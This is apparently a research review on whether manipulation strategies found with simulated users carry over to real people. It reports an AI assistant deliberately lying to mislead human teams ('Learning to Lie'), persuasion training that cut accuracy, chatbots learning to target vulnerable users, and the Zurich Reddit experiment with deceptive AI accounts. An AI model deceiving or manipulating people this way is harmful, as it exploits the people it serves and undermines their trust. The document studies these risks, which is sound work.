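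In the dynamic track, however, an intuitive program called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick) got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that RaCaS beat every other entry in either track, so the CATIE schedule's victory must refer to the static track. Even there, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, their best intuitive schedule reached about 64% and was not significantly behind the winner. RaCaS's higher score doesn't prove that intuition is better than modelling, because dynamic programs have the advantage of reacting to participants. The results suggest that a good model can match or slightly beat good intuition in this task, and that a poor model can do worse than either.

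### A weakness that reward-learning models lack

RaCaS is also an example of an omitted vulnerability. When its designers tested static schedules on colleagues, they kept hearing that the colleagues had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern, even when it earns them nothing extra.

Their program first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, then every fourth, and finally every fifth. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. The program mostly put the other option's rewards where a participant who kept choosing the target would miss them.

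A Q-learner assigns no value to a pattern in the payments, so searching one for weaknesses would not have revealed people's preference for the pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that models based only on learning from rewards can't currently account for some of their results. They don't know whether people liked the predictability, the feeling of control or the lower risk.

A recurrent network could learn people's taste for patterns, but only from data that contained suitable examples. Dezfouli and colleagues' records came from Dan and Loewenstein's preparations for the competition, which used schedules that were fixed in advance and so couldn't pause a pattern when someone chose the other option. The adversary's 70% therefore may not be the most influence possible in this task. An intuitive program did about as well, apparently by using a different weakness, and its designers think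 they could improve it.

The influence on RaCaS's participants was large, but it cost them very little money. They earned about 25 rewards on average, the same as they could expect from clicking at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly earned 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the others, a difference of less than four cents.

The competition results also help estimate the margin of error in the transfer ratio of 0.76. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' figures imply that individual results had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the results of Dezfouli and colleagues' 157 participants varied as much, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.66 to 0.86. In that case, the loss in transfer is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

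### An assistant that misled its team

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), teams of three university students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered separately, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and divided points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to members with the right answer, so it helped to know whom to trust.

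For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave the right answer 75% of the time. In the last 15 it tried to lower the team's score by choosing in each round whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the student with the best record so far if that student was wrong. Lying too often would cost the assistant the team's trust, so it had to predict how the students would respond. The researchers compared two models for this:

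- The cognitive model, adapted from earlier research on trust, counts how often each member has been right or wrong and converts the counts into an estimate of trust.
- The data-driven model is a small neural network fitted to how earlier teams had divided their points. It uses the results of the last five rounds.

Thirteen teams faced an assistant that planned with the data-driven model, and their scores fell significantly below their own earlier average (p < 0.01). Scores also fell for the 12 teams whose assistant used the cognitive model, but not significantly (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues call both attacks effective, which is too strong for the second. But with only 12 teams, the result doesn't show that it was harmless.

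The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05), which fits the idea that a better model of people makes a more dangerous adversary. In tests on held-out teams, the cognitive model predicted individual point allocations less accurately than assuming that everyone gets the same number of points. However, the two assistants also had different rewards and planned over different numbers of rounds, so the quality of the model may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also didn't include an assistant that lied at random. Any teammate who often gives wrong answers will hurt a team, so the results don't show how much extra damage came from planning the lies.

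The researchers later gave the records of these games, including the students' chats, to several language models and asked them to divide the points. Every model's score fell significantly during the attack, even though the researchers had warned in the instructions that a teammate might be malicious. In this case, testing the attack on language models in place of the students would have correctly predicted that it works on people. But the models could read the students' own discussions, which would not be available if the whole team were simulated.

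### Images altered to fool machines

The effect on people can also be far smaller than the effect on a model. Barely noticeable changes to a picture can make an image-recognition network mistake a vase for a cat. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked whether such changes also influence people.

In one experiment, the researchers made two altered copies of the same picture, such as a picture of an omelette. They optimised one copy so that a group of networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. Participants looked at both copies for as long as they liked, then chose which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. People who preferred the clearer or less distorted copy would choose the same one for both questions, so a preference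 that changed with the question had to come from the content of the alterations.

With the smallest alterations, which changed each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the copy that the researchers intended 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. With a baseline of 50%, the transfer ratio is

(52 − 50) / (85.3 − 50) = 2 / 35.3 ≈ 0.06

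Altering the images had a small but statistically reliable effect on people's choices, and the effect grew with larger alterations. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The networks learned from less varied experience than people do, and they were trained only to classify pictures, whereas people also use vision for many other purposes. Participants' attention may also have wandered, which would pull their answers towards 50%.

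This result shows that testing on a second simulator instead of people can greatly overstate an effect. The alterations exploited something general, since they worked very well on a network they were not designed for and people responded in the same direction. But the second network would have predicted an effect on people about 18 times too large.

Earlier evidence gave less support for any effect on people. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks on images designed to fool the networks, and that agreement varied greatly between people and images. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for details such as the answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues address some of these problems by asking two questions about the same pair of pictures. One can reasonably accept their small effect and still doubt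 that people and networks see these images in much the same way.

### Why conversation may be harder

The transfer ratio of 0.76 comes from a task that was unusually easy to model. In each round of the two-square task, the participant chooses left or right and either wins or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes per round and 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories of five rounds. The 484 recorded sessions contain about 46,000 stretches of five rounds, an average of about 45 for each possible history. Some histories will be much rarer, but the adversary can't easily create a recent history that is unlike anything in the records.

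A chat assistant can easily write messages unlike any in the records. Dezfouli and colleagues' remedy of using a very small network wouldn't work here, because a network with ten cells is too small to process a sales pitch. A simulated customer has to run on something like a language model, which has far more room for strange responses to unfamiliar messages. But a language model is also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict reactions to a new message much better than a small network trained on a few hundred people could. We can't tell from the choice experiments which of these differences matters more.

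The tasks were also short, with feedback after every round. Musaffar and colleagues say that their data-driven model depends on prompt feedback about who was right, and that results in real tasks are often delayed or ambiguous. Their students came to distrust the assistant that used this model, but only after it had done some damage. A customer who buys something unsuitable may not discover the mistake for weeks, so a manipulative assistant could avoid suspicion for longer.

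These experiments could overstate or understate how well the same strategies would work elsewhere. Participants playing for cents had little reason to resist, so the same trick may be weaker when more money is involved. But they were also not lonely, in debt or attached to the program they were playing against, and people who are may be easier to exploit.

A developer could make a conversation more like a choice task by restricting the assistant to a short menu of tactics. With four tactics and ten messages, there are about a million possible sequences, and data from a few thousand consenting customers might be enough to model how people respond to the tactics and their timing. An adversary trained on that model could learn, for example, that a false claim about stock is more effective after an early honest remark, but it could not learn a tactic missing from the menu.

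## Persuasion tested on both simulated and real people

A fixed set of tactics is easy to model, but most persuasion uses ordinary language. Several research groups have therefore tested the same persuasive texts and conversations on real people and on language models playing people. The simulated people usually respond in roughly the same pattern as real people but far more strongly, although simulation can also underestimate an effect.

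### The environmental persuasion study

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) reports one of the most direct comparisons. The researchers tested whether AI could make people more willing to protect the environment, using 1,200 real people, 1,200 simulations based on real participants' data, and 1,200 invented personas. Participants in all three groups talked to a personalised chatbot, talked to a standard one, or read a fixed text. The persuasion followed one of four strategies: appealing to moral values, focusing on concrete actions, asking participants to think about their future selves, or letting the language model choose its own approach.

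The table gives averages estimated by regression.

| | Real people | Simulations of participants | Synthetic personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to protect the environment | 0.705 to 0.720 | 0.775 to 0.891 | 0.671 to 0.839 |
| Rise in intention | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.169 |
| Rise in sustainable consumption | 0.017 | 0.139 | 0.246 |

If we treat each group's starting score as its no-influence baseline, the transfer ratio for intentions is about 0.13 (0.015/0.116) with the simulations of participants and 0.09 with the synthetic personas. For consumption, the ratios are 0.12 and 0.07. Basing the simulations on real participants therefore helped, but these simulations still overestimated the effect about eightfold. The true ratios for intentions may be lower, because the paper also gives people's rise in intention as 0.007, which doesn't match its averages.

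The starting score is a poor baseline, though, because simulated people may change their answers whatever they read. The study has some evidence of this from a question that works like a placebo test. The researchers asked participants how they already behaved, which a short intervention shouldn't change. Real people's answers stayed about the same, but both simulated groups reported greener behaviour afterwards. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards socially desirable answers.

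The study's control group read a persuasive text, so comparing it with the chatbot groups shows only whether conversation is more persuasive than reading. A group that received no persuasion would have shown how much of the change came from the messages.

The results provide little evidence about which strategy works best on people. In a regression on sustainable choices, only thinking about one's future self had a significant effect (coefficient 0.21, p = 0.001), but the regression combined data from people with data from two artificial groups. The researchers also compared how the strategies ranked in each group. With only four strategies, however, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and a random ranking would put the right strategy first a quarter of the time.

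The researchers had also chosen the strategies by testing candidates on 15,000 synthetic agents, so the strategies were likely to be somewhat less effective on people. This process may have excluded strategies that only work on people.

### Ranking messages and measuring their effect

Other studies have found simulated people more accurate at ranking messages. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, a 2026 paper in Nature led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. The researchers asked GPT-4 to respond as a representative sample of Americans would, and compared its answers with and without each message or other treatment. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the 469 real ones, including those from studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4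 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people.

But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. The newspaper adds that human forecasters made the same mistake. In another 15 very large studies, which tested 606 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated less well with the results.

The gap can be much larger than twofold. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulates an earlier experiment in which people read news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. Simulated people with ordinary demographic profiles reproduced the pattern of effects well (correlation 0.85). But a message changed their opinions on its own topic by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for real people, a transfer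 ratio of 0.16. The paper's improved personas reduced the simulated effect to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four to five times the real effect.

The 0.85 may also overstate how well the simulation ranks messages. It comes from a table of four messages and five outcomes, and in most pairings the outcome concerns a different topic from the message. A simulator can get much of the table right by predicting that a message about crime mainly affects opinions about crime.

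Whether it is enough for a simulation to rank tactics correctly depends on the decision. A charity choosing between two appeals needs to know only which one works better, but a company deciding whether its sales assistant is too manipulative to release needs to know how many customers would buy against their interests. A tactic that raises sales by 30 points in simulation could raise them by 15 points, or by two, among real customers and still rank first in both settings.

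Simulators inflated effects by factors of about two, six and eight in the three studies, which used different models, messages and outcomes. A developer with a new simulator and a new kind of message therefore can't correct the simulated effect by dividing it by the factor from one of these studies.

Small differences in rank are not reliable either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that rankings from language models are coarser than they look, and that only comparisons with human results can show by how much. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) suggests where the models go wrong, using an online forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed their minds. Language models agreed with people about the strongest signs of a persuasive reply but gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. They also preferred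 replies that stayed close to the topic and were neatly formatted, whereas people responded more to new content and assertive language.

In a manipulation test, these differences could hide the effect of a guilt trip and exaggerate the effect of a claim to expertise. The models also became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to judge the exchange as observers instead of playing the person who had posted. Rewording the instructions can therefore change how risky the same message appears.

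The Nature paper tested messages and other treatments from ordinary social science experiments, which nobody had chosen for their effect on GPT-4. A simulator that ranks these well may still rank a message optimised to persuade it much too high.

### When simulation underestimates an effect

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found errors in both directions. They simulated a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. The experiment measured beliefs, support for climate policies, and the number of trees (up to eight) that people earned through a work task.

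The three language models tended to overestimate effects on beliefs and policy support. But for one exercise, writing a letter as one's future self, they predicted a lower effect on the tree-planting task than the real one, which doesn't by itself show that the exercise made people do more work. Li and Ji suggest that such exercises depend on experience that isn't in the text. Participants have to imagine a future life and write about it, whereas the language models only read a description of the exercise. Simulated customers may be just as unreliable for predicting how real customers would respond to a conversation that asks them to imagine their own future.

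The models also linked attitudes to actions too closely. Among real people, the correlation between believing in climate change and doing the work was 0.11. For one model, it was 0.39 under basic instructions and 0.75 when the researchers told it to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. Similarly, a simulated customer may buy whatever it has learned to like, even when a real customer with the same opinion might not.

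Li and Ji's most useful result for developers checking a simulator is that accuracy on individual answers doesn't guarantee accuracy on the effects of interventions. The language models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points out of 100 on average, about the same as standard statistical models fitted to human data. But they missed the effects of the interventions by about 9 points, twice as much as the statistical models did. Showing the language models six real answers from similar people in the same experimental group made their answers more realistic but made their estimates of the effects worse in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on the tree-planting task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

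A developer who chose the most realistic simulated customers could therefore get a worse test of manipulation. Li and Ji used small, inexpensive models and didn't fine-tune any of them, so better simulators may have less of this problem. They recommend using simulated effects to decide what to test on people, and reporting the results separately for each kind of outcome and intervention.

### Systems tuned on people's reactions

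People can be easier to influence than the small effects in the environmental study suggest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training for persuasion made some models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

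One of these methods fitted a model to how much previous participants had changed their minds, then used it to choose the most promising of several replies at each turn. The model is in effect a very limited user simulator that only predicts changes of opinion. Optimising against it worked on new people, probably in part because the model was fitted to people's reactions to persuasion rather than to general text. The same approach transferred well in the two-square task, but here it was applied to open conversation.

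Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with human experts in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A test on simulated users that finds no risk should count for little against results like these, at least for political opinions and donations.

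Other studies find a smaller advantage or none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared AI and human persuaders and found them about equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied widely between studies, so a particular system could be much more persuasive than the average.

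People may also learn to resist over repeated attempts, which a single message can't show. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI persuaded people more often than human persuaders who had a financial incentive, but its advantage shrank during the experiment. People who had resisted one deceptive attempt by the AI were much less likely to comply with later ones.

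### How to test a strategy found in simulation

Suppose the online shop's developer finds a tactic that works well on simulated customers and wants to test it on people. The developer should preregister the trial by publishing the main outcome, the sample size and the planned analysis before collecting data. Otherwise, the developer could measure sales, satisfaction and intentions, then report whichever changed most. That would add a second round of selection to the one that produced the tactic.

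The trial needs at least three groups:

- One has a conversation of the same length about the same product, without any persuasive tactic. This gives the no-influence baseline that the environmental study lacked.
- Another meets a strategy that a skilled salesperson has designed. If both strategies work equally well, the search may only have rediscovered ordinary selling.
- The third meets the strategy found in simulation.

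A fourth group could be exposed to a tactic that failed in simulation but that psychologists expect to work on people. Without this group, the trial could detect weaknesses that only the simulated users have, but not human weaknesses that the simulation lacks. None of the participants should be people whose data was used to fit the simulator, because it may predict their behavior unusually well.

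The developer also has to decide how many people to recruit. Let e be the simulated effect in standard deviations and t the transfer ratio that the developer expects. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / (t × e)²

people. With the simulated framing effect of 0.64, the formula gives 39 people per group if the whole effect carries over, 154 if half does, and about 3,800 if a tenth does. The real framing effect was 0.10, which requires 1,570. A trial with 39 people per group would have had only about a 7% chance of detecting it, and the developer might have wrongly concluded that the messages had no effect on people.

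The developer should measure the outcome again after several weeks. The effect of a sales pitch may fade overnight, or customers may regret a purchase only when the bill arrives. Some people will ignore the follow-up, so the developer needs to recruit extra participants and check whether those who drop out differ between groups.

### Consent and harmless stand-ins

Researchers can be honest about a trial's general purpose even if the tactic it tests is deceptive. Participants can agree to talk to an AI that may try to influence them, without knowing which tactic it will use. They should be able to leave at any time without losing their payment.

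Consent may weaken the effect, because people who expect persuasion are more careful. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who first acted out how a language model is trained had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI. If half would otherwise give in, this reduces the share to about 37%. People learn much less from a consent form than from that exercise, but a trial with consent may still underestimate the effect on unsuspecting customers.

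Researchers can replace a harmful goal with a harmless one that involves the same kind of influence. *Train Yourself as an LLM* included scenarios about a charity donation and a hotel recommendation, and Yu and colleagues trained assistants on the Persuasion for Good task, which also concerns donations. In the shop example, participants could choose between two equally good mugs. The drawback is that people may resist far more when they have something to lose, or far less when they are desperate.

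After the trial, the researchers should explain the tactic, correct any false claims and let participants withdraw their data. This debriefing conflicts with the delayed measure, because explaining the tactic may undo its effect. Researchers can postpone the explanation for a few weeks if the worst consequence is that a participant ends up with a slightly less attractive mug. If participants might act on a false belief about their health, researchers have to debrief them immediately.

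The researchers also need rules for stopping early. A single report of serious distress may be reason enough to pause, whether or not the result is statistically significant. Stopping because the tactic seems to work requires a stricter significance threshold at each check, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. With five checks at the 5% level, the risk rises to about 14%.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

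Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit users without their consent. Over several months, the researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, without the users or moderators knowing. Some accounts invented personal histories, including one that claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault. The experiment became public in April 2025.

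The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting. The moderators replied that users had come to talk to people and had never agreed to be test subjects. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

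The researchers were right that people may behave differently when they know about an experiment, but this doesn't seem to justify what they did, because much of what they wanted to know was available by other means. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects in people who had agreed to take part in a study, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used existing exchanges between forum users. Researchers could also tell volunteers that some of the accounts they meet will be AI, without saying which ones. This would be less realistic, but people could choose whether to take part.

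Checking each comment was also a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can remove a dangerous claim but can't tell whether an invented story about sexual assault will distress a particular reader. Since the researchers didn't get users' consent, they couldn't exclude people at special risk, and they had not arranged for users to report distress to them during the experiment.

### What researchers cannot test on people

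Some persuasion experiments would be unacceptable even with consent. Researchers can't try to talk people into ruinous debt, self-harm or stopping essential medication to test a strategy. They can't deliberately make lonely people dependent on a chatbot for months, or expose someone in a mental health crisis to pressure that a simulator predicts will be effective. Experiments that substitute harmless decisions show only how a tactic influences small choices.

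Letting a system learn freely from live reactions is also unacceptable if it could adopt seriously harmful strategies. The researchers would not know in advance what participants were agreeing to, and the system might find the most vulnerable participant before anyone noticed.

Researchers can still study some of these harms by trying to reduce them. If a companion app already pressures users to stay, researchers can remove the pressure for a random half of consenting users and compare how the two groups are doing months later. This exposes nobody to more pressure than they already face, and it measures effects on people using the app in their own lives. But this works only for tactics already in use, and if a tactic proves harmful early on, the researchers have to remove it for everyone and end the comparison.

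## What simulated results can support in claims about manipulation risk

Nobody can ethically test the most serious forms of manipulation on people, so developers and regulators will sometimes have only simulated results to go on. What they can conclude depends on which of three claims they want to make:

- The training claim is that a training process can produce manipulation if users respond in a certain way.
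- The human claim is that people do respond that way.
- The deployment claim is that a particular system will manipulate people at a certain rate after release.

In the online shop, the training claim might be that an assistant rewarded for sales will learn to pressure customers late at night if tired customers give in. The human claim is that tired customers do give in. The deployment claim might be that this assistant will push three in a thousand customers into a purchase they regret. A headline like "AI learns to manipulate users" could mean any of these, and many readers will assume it means the deployment claim.

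### From a possibility to a rate

Each kind of study supports some of these claims better than others.

| Kind of study | Training claim | Human claim | Deployment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a system on simulated users | Direct evidence | None | None |
| Training on a fitted model, then trying the strategy on people | Direct evidence | Direct evidence, for that task | Little |
| Telling a model to manipulate volunteers | None | Direct evidence, at low stakes | Little |
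| Sending an automated user to talk to released systems | None | None | How often the system tries, but not how often it succeeds |
| Records of real use | Little | Some, but causes are hard to separate | The best evidence |

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained belong in the first row, the two-square choice task in the second, and the audit of how companion apps reply to farewells in the fourth.

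A forecast needs several numbers that simulated training can't supply. Suppose 10,000 customers talk to the shop's assistant. The number it pushes into a bad purchase is

10,000 × (share of customers who are susceptible) × (share of those on whom it uses the tactic) × (share of those who give in because of it)

With values of 2%, 60% and 20%, the result is 24 customers. But if the developer knows only that the values lie within 0.5–4%, 40–80% and 10–40%, the result could be anywhere from 2 to 128. Simulated training can help estimate how often the assistant would use the tactic on susceptible customers, but the other two values have to come from data on real people.

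### What a possible explanation is worth

Economists also build models of imaginary people, and philosophers of science have asked what we can learn from these models. *How-possibly explanations in economics* (Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, 2021) distinguishes how-actually explanations, which identify what did cause something, from how-possibly explanations, which identify what could have caused it. *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) argues that a model simply provides evidence for how-possibly claims. That evidence can therefore be weak, even though the claim is only about what is possible.

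What a simulated result can support depends on the kind of possibility it shows. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien point out that pressure from the Catholic organisation Opus Dei could logically have made General Motors abandon its electric car in 2002, but this wasn't economically possible because Opus Dei didn't have that much influence over a major company. Claims about manipulation usually depend on whether a person could respond as the simulated user does. The shop's repeated phrase shows how software with a bug can respond, which is very little evidence of how customers could.

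A model that matches nothing in the world can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Researchers studying cooperation had sometimes assumed, at least implicitly, that people need to be in geographic clusters for cooperation to last. In 2002, Robert Axelrod and colleagues simulated players who kept the same randomly chosen partners throughout, and these players did as well as players with fixed neighbours. This refuted the assumption even though people weren't living in such random networks at the time.

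The study in which chatbots learned to target 2% of users also refutes a general claim, that safety training will always stop a chatbot from learning to harm a small minority. The refutation holds even if the minority is simulated. A result like this is less useful if nobody believed the claim it refutes. For example, a simulation showing that an assistant rewarded for sales can learn to exploit a bug is less useful because hardly anyone doubts it.

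A model can also suggest an explanation for something that has already happened. By the 1970s, countries with similar technology were selling each other similar products, such as cars, which the standard theory of trade could not explain. The economist Paul Krugman built a simple model in which economies of scale were enough to produce such trade. Nothing known at the time ruled this out, so economists had a new explanation to test, although later tests gave mixed results.

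Similarly, simulated training on thumbs-up ratings makes short-term feedback a credible cause of the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But if OpenAI's records had shown that the update didn't use such feedback, that explanation would have been wrong, however well it worked in simulation.

### How realistic a simulation has to be

A realistic simulation isn't always better. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two famous models. One is a working physical model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to find out whether a dam would improve the water supply. The engineers calibrated the model's pumps with measurements from the Bay because they needed to know what would happen in that particular place. The model indicated that the dam would not help and would cause an ecological disaster.

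In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated residents have a single preference about their neighbours, and that is enough to divide the neighbourhoods. Adding house prices and school districts would have made the model more like a real city, but it would have been harder to tell what caused the division.

A test of the training claim can be simple, like Schelling's model. If a simulated customer has forty realistic traits and the assistant learns to manipulate it, it is hard to tell which trait the assistant used. A simulated customer with one known weakness makes a clearer experiment. But a shop deciding whether to release its assistant is in the engineers' position and needs a model that someone has checked against the shop's own customers.

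### How much a result should change a belief

A worked example shows how strongly a simulated result supports the claim that a strategy works on people. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate strategies, 20 of which would work on people, so each has a 20% chance of working before any test. The simulation gives a positive result for 70% of the strategies that work on people and 40% of those that don't.

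| | Would work on people | Would not work on people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in simulation | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Negative in simulation | 6 | 48 | 54 |

Of the 46 strategies with positive results, 14 work on people. As a formula, this is

P(works | positive) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 30%

The finding raises the developer's estimate of the chance that the strategy works on people from 20% to 30%, so it probably still doesn't. A negative result lowers the estimate only to 11% (6 out of 54), which is far too high to rule out the risk.

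Stress tests can make a positive result much more informative by removing artifacts. If they cut the rate of positive results among 80 useless strategies from 40% to 10%, false positives fall from 32 to 8. With 14 true positives, the probability that a strategy with a positive result works then rises from 30% (14 out of 46) to 64% (14 out of 22).

But stress tests may also discard some strategies that work on real people. If the share of working strategies that pass falls from 70% to 50%, a positive result raises the belief to 56%. A negative result lowers it to 12%, which is slightly less reassuring than a negative result without the stress tests.

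If a simulator omits a human vulnerability, its results may provide no information about it. A simulated customer who never gets tired will respond to late-night pressure the same way whether or not that pressure works on people, so the developer's belief should stay at 20% whatever the result.

These percentages are illustrative. To estimate them for a real simulator, a developer would have to test strategies on people, including some that failed in simulation.

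A change in belief matters only if it can change a decision. Suppose the shop could prevent the harm by paying someone to review sales conversations, at a tenth of what the harm would cost. The reviewer is worth paying for if the chance of harm is above 10%. With the original simulator, that chance is 20% before the test, 30% after a positive result and 11% after a negative one, so the shop should hire the reviewer in every case and the simulation doesn't help it decide. If stress tests reduce false positives without ruling out any real strategies, the chance after a negative result falls to about 8%, and the shop could reasonably do without the reviewer.

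### Acting on simulated warnings

People who want to act on simulated results can argue that waiting for better evidence means waiting until users are harmed. Many precautions also depend only on the claim that training on user ratings can make a chatbot treat some users badly. A company can check whether this has happened to its own chatbot without knowing exactly how many users are vulnerable.

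Williams and colleagues also cite some supporting evidence from humans. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead a language model to mislead its raters about factual questions and code. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. They therefore regard the study as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users.

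The argument depends on the simulated weakness being plausible in at least a small minority of people. Among millions of users, almost any weakness is plausible in somebody, so the argument doesn't help a company decide which tactics to prepare for. False alarms are also a problem. In the worked example, 32 of the 46 warnings are false without stress tests, and a company that investigated all 46 might stop taking such warnings seriously.

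Simulated results therefore work best as early warnings when the precautions they prompt take little effort and don't assume a particular tactic. One such precaution is to inspect how a trained chatbot behaves in conversations like those it trained on. Williams and colleagues note that only those who trained the model can do this, because other conversations may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. An outside auditor would need access to the training conversations.

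### Whether simulations can inform policy

Critics can reply that simulated results should not guide policy because they depend too much on researchers' choices. Winecoff and colleagues offer good evidence of this dependence. They compare four simulation studies of filter bubbles, in which a recommender shows people an ever narrower range of content. Two suggested that recommenders make users too similar or serve minorities badly. The other two traced the problem to users' own preferences and behaviour, and suggested that recommenders only change how fast it develops, or even prevent it.

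The studies are hard to reconcile because some measured whether each person's choices narrowed over time, and others measured whether different people's choices became more alike. One study measured both and found that recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike.

Winecoff and colleagues also spent months replicating a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which measured how similarly pairs of like-minded users behave. The original study paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes. The replication team at first paired them by their true tastes, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. Under the original measure, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one that knew their tastes perfectly, but under the other measure, two common types of recommender made them less alike than the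 ideal one did. Both measures are reasonable, so a regulator who saw only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Studies of simulated manipulation involve at least as many choices. Researchers decide what counts as a harmful reply, which language model judges it, and what the simulated vulnerable users reward. The critics seem right that nobody should base policy on a rate from such a study. For example, if a rule allows manipulation in at most 1% of conversations, simulated conversations can't show that a company complies.

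The criticism is weaker against rules that need only the training claim. For example, a regulator could require companies that train on user ratings to check whether their systems target vulnerable users. This rule makes sense as long as targeting can happen and the check is affordable. The result's dependence on assumptions also matters less if the result appears with different measures and simulated users.

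### Simulation as a filter

A more modest use of simulation is to choose what to test on people. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) supports this approach, arguing that simulation can identify good candidates for deployment and catch problems that would otherwise appear only after release, but that success in simulation does not by itself justify claiming success in the real world.

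In the worked example, a developer with good stress tests would try 22 strategies on people instead of 100 and still find 14 of the 20 that work. This saves money and exposes far fewer volunteers to attempted manipulation.

The main problem is that six of the 78 strategies the filter rejected actually work. A developer who never tests rejected strategies won't find those six or learn the filter's error rate. Adding ten randomly chosen rejected strategies to the human trial would give a 57% chance of including at least one that works.

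Where a harmless human test exists, the best use of simulation seems to be as a filter for what to test on people. Where none exists, as with pressure on someone in a mental health crisis, developers have to rely on early warnings and careful monitoring after release.

### OpenAI's tests and its removal of persuasion

In MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, two of OpenAI's older tests, one language model tries to persuade another to pay or to say a particular word. Developers can easily rerun these tests on every new model. But because the target is simulated, the persuader may score high by exploiting a quirk that people don't have, or score low because the target lacks a weakness that people do have. The tests don't support claims about the effects of training either, because the persuading model doesn't learn from its successes.

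OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

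Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. Manipulation that works through months of growing dependence would be hard to fit under the last criterion, and the weaknesses of model-on-model tests make it hard to measure.

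Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category, OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria. The complaint is fair, because if persuasion is too hard to measure, that is a reason to work on better measurements.

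OpenAI may change the policy again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cites the Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber capabilities as reasons for concern. Neither reason has much to do with persuasion, so the rewrite may well leave the framework's treatment of persuasion unchanged.

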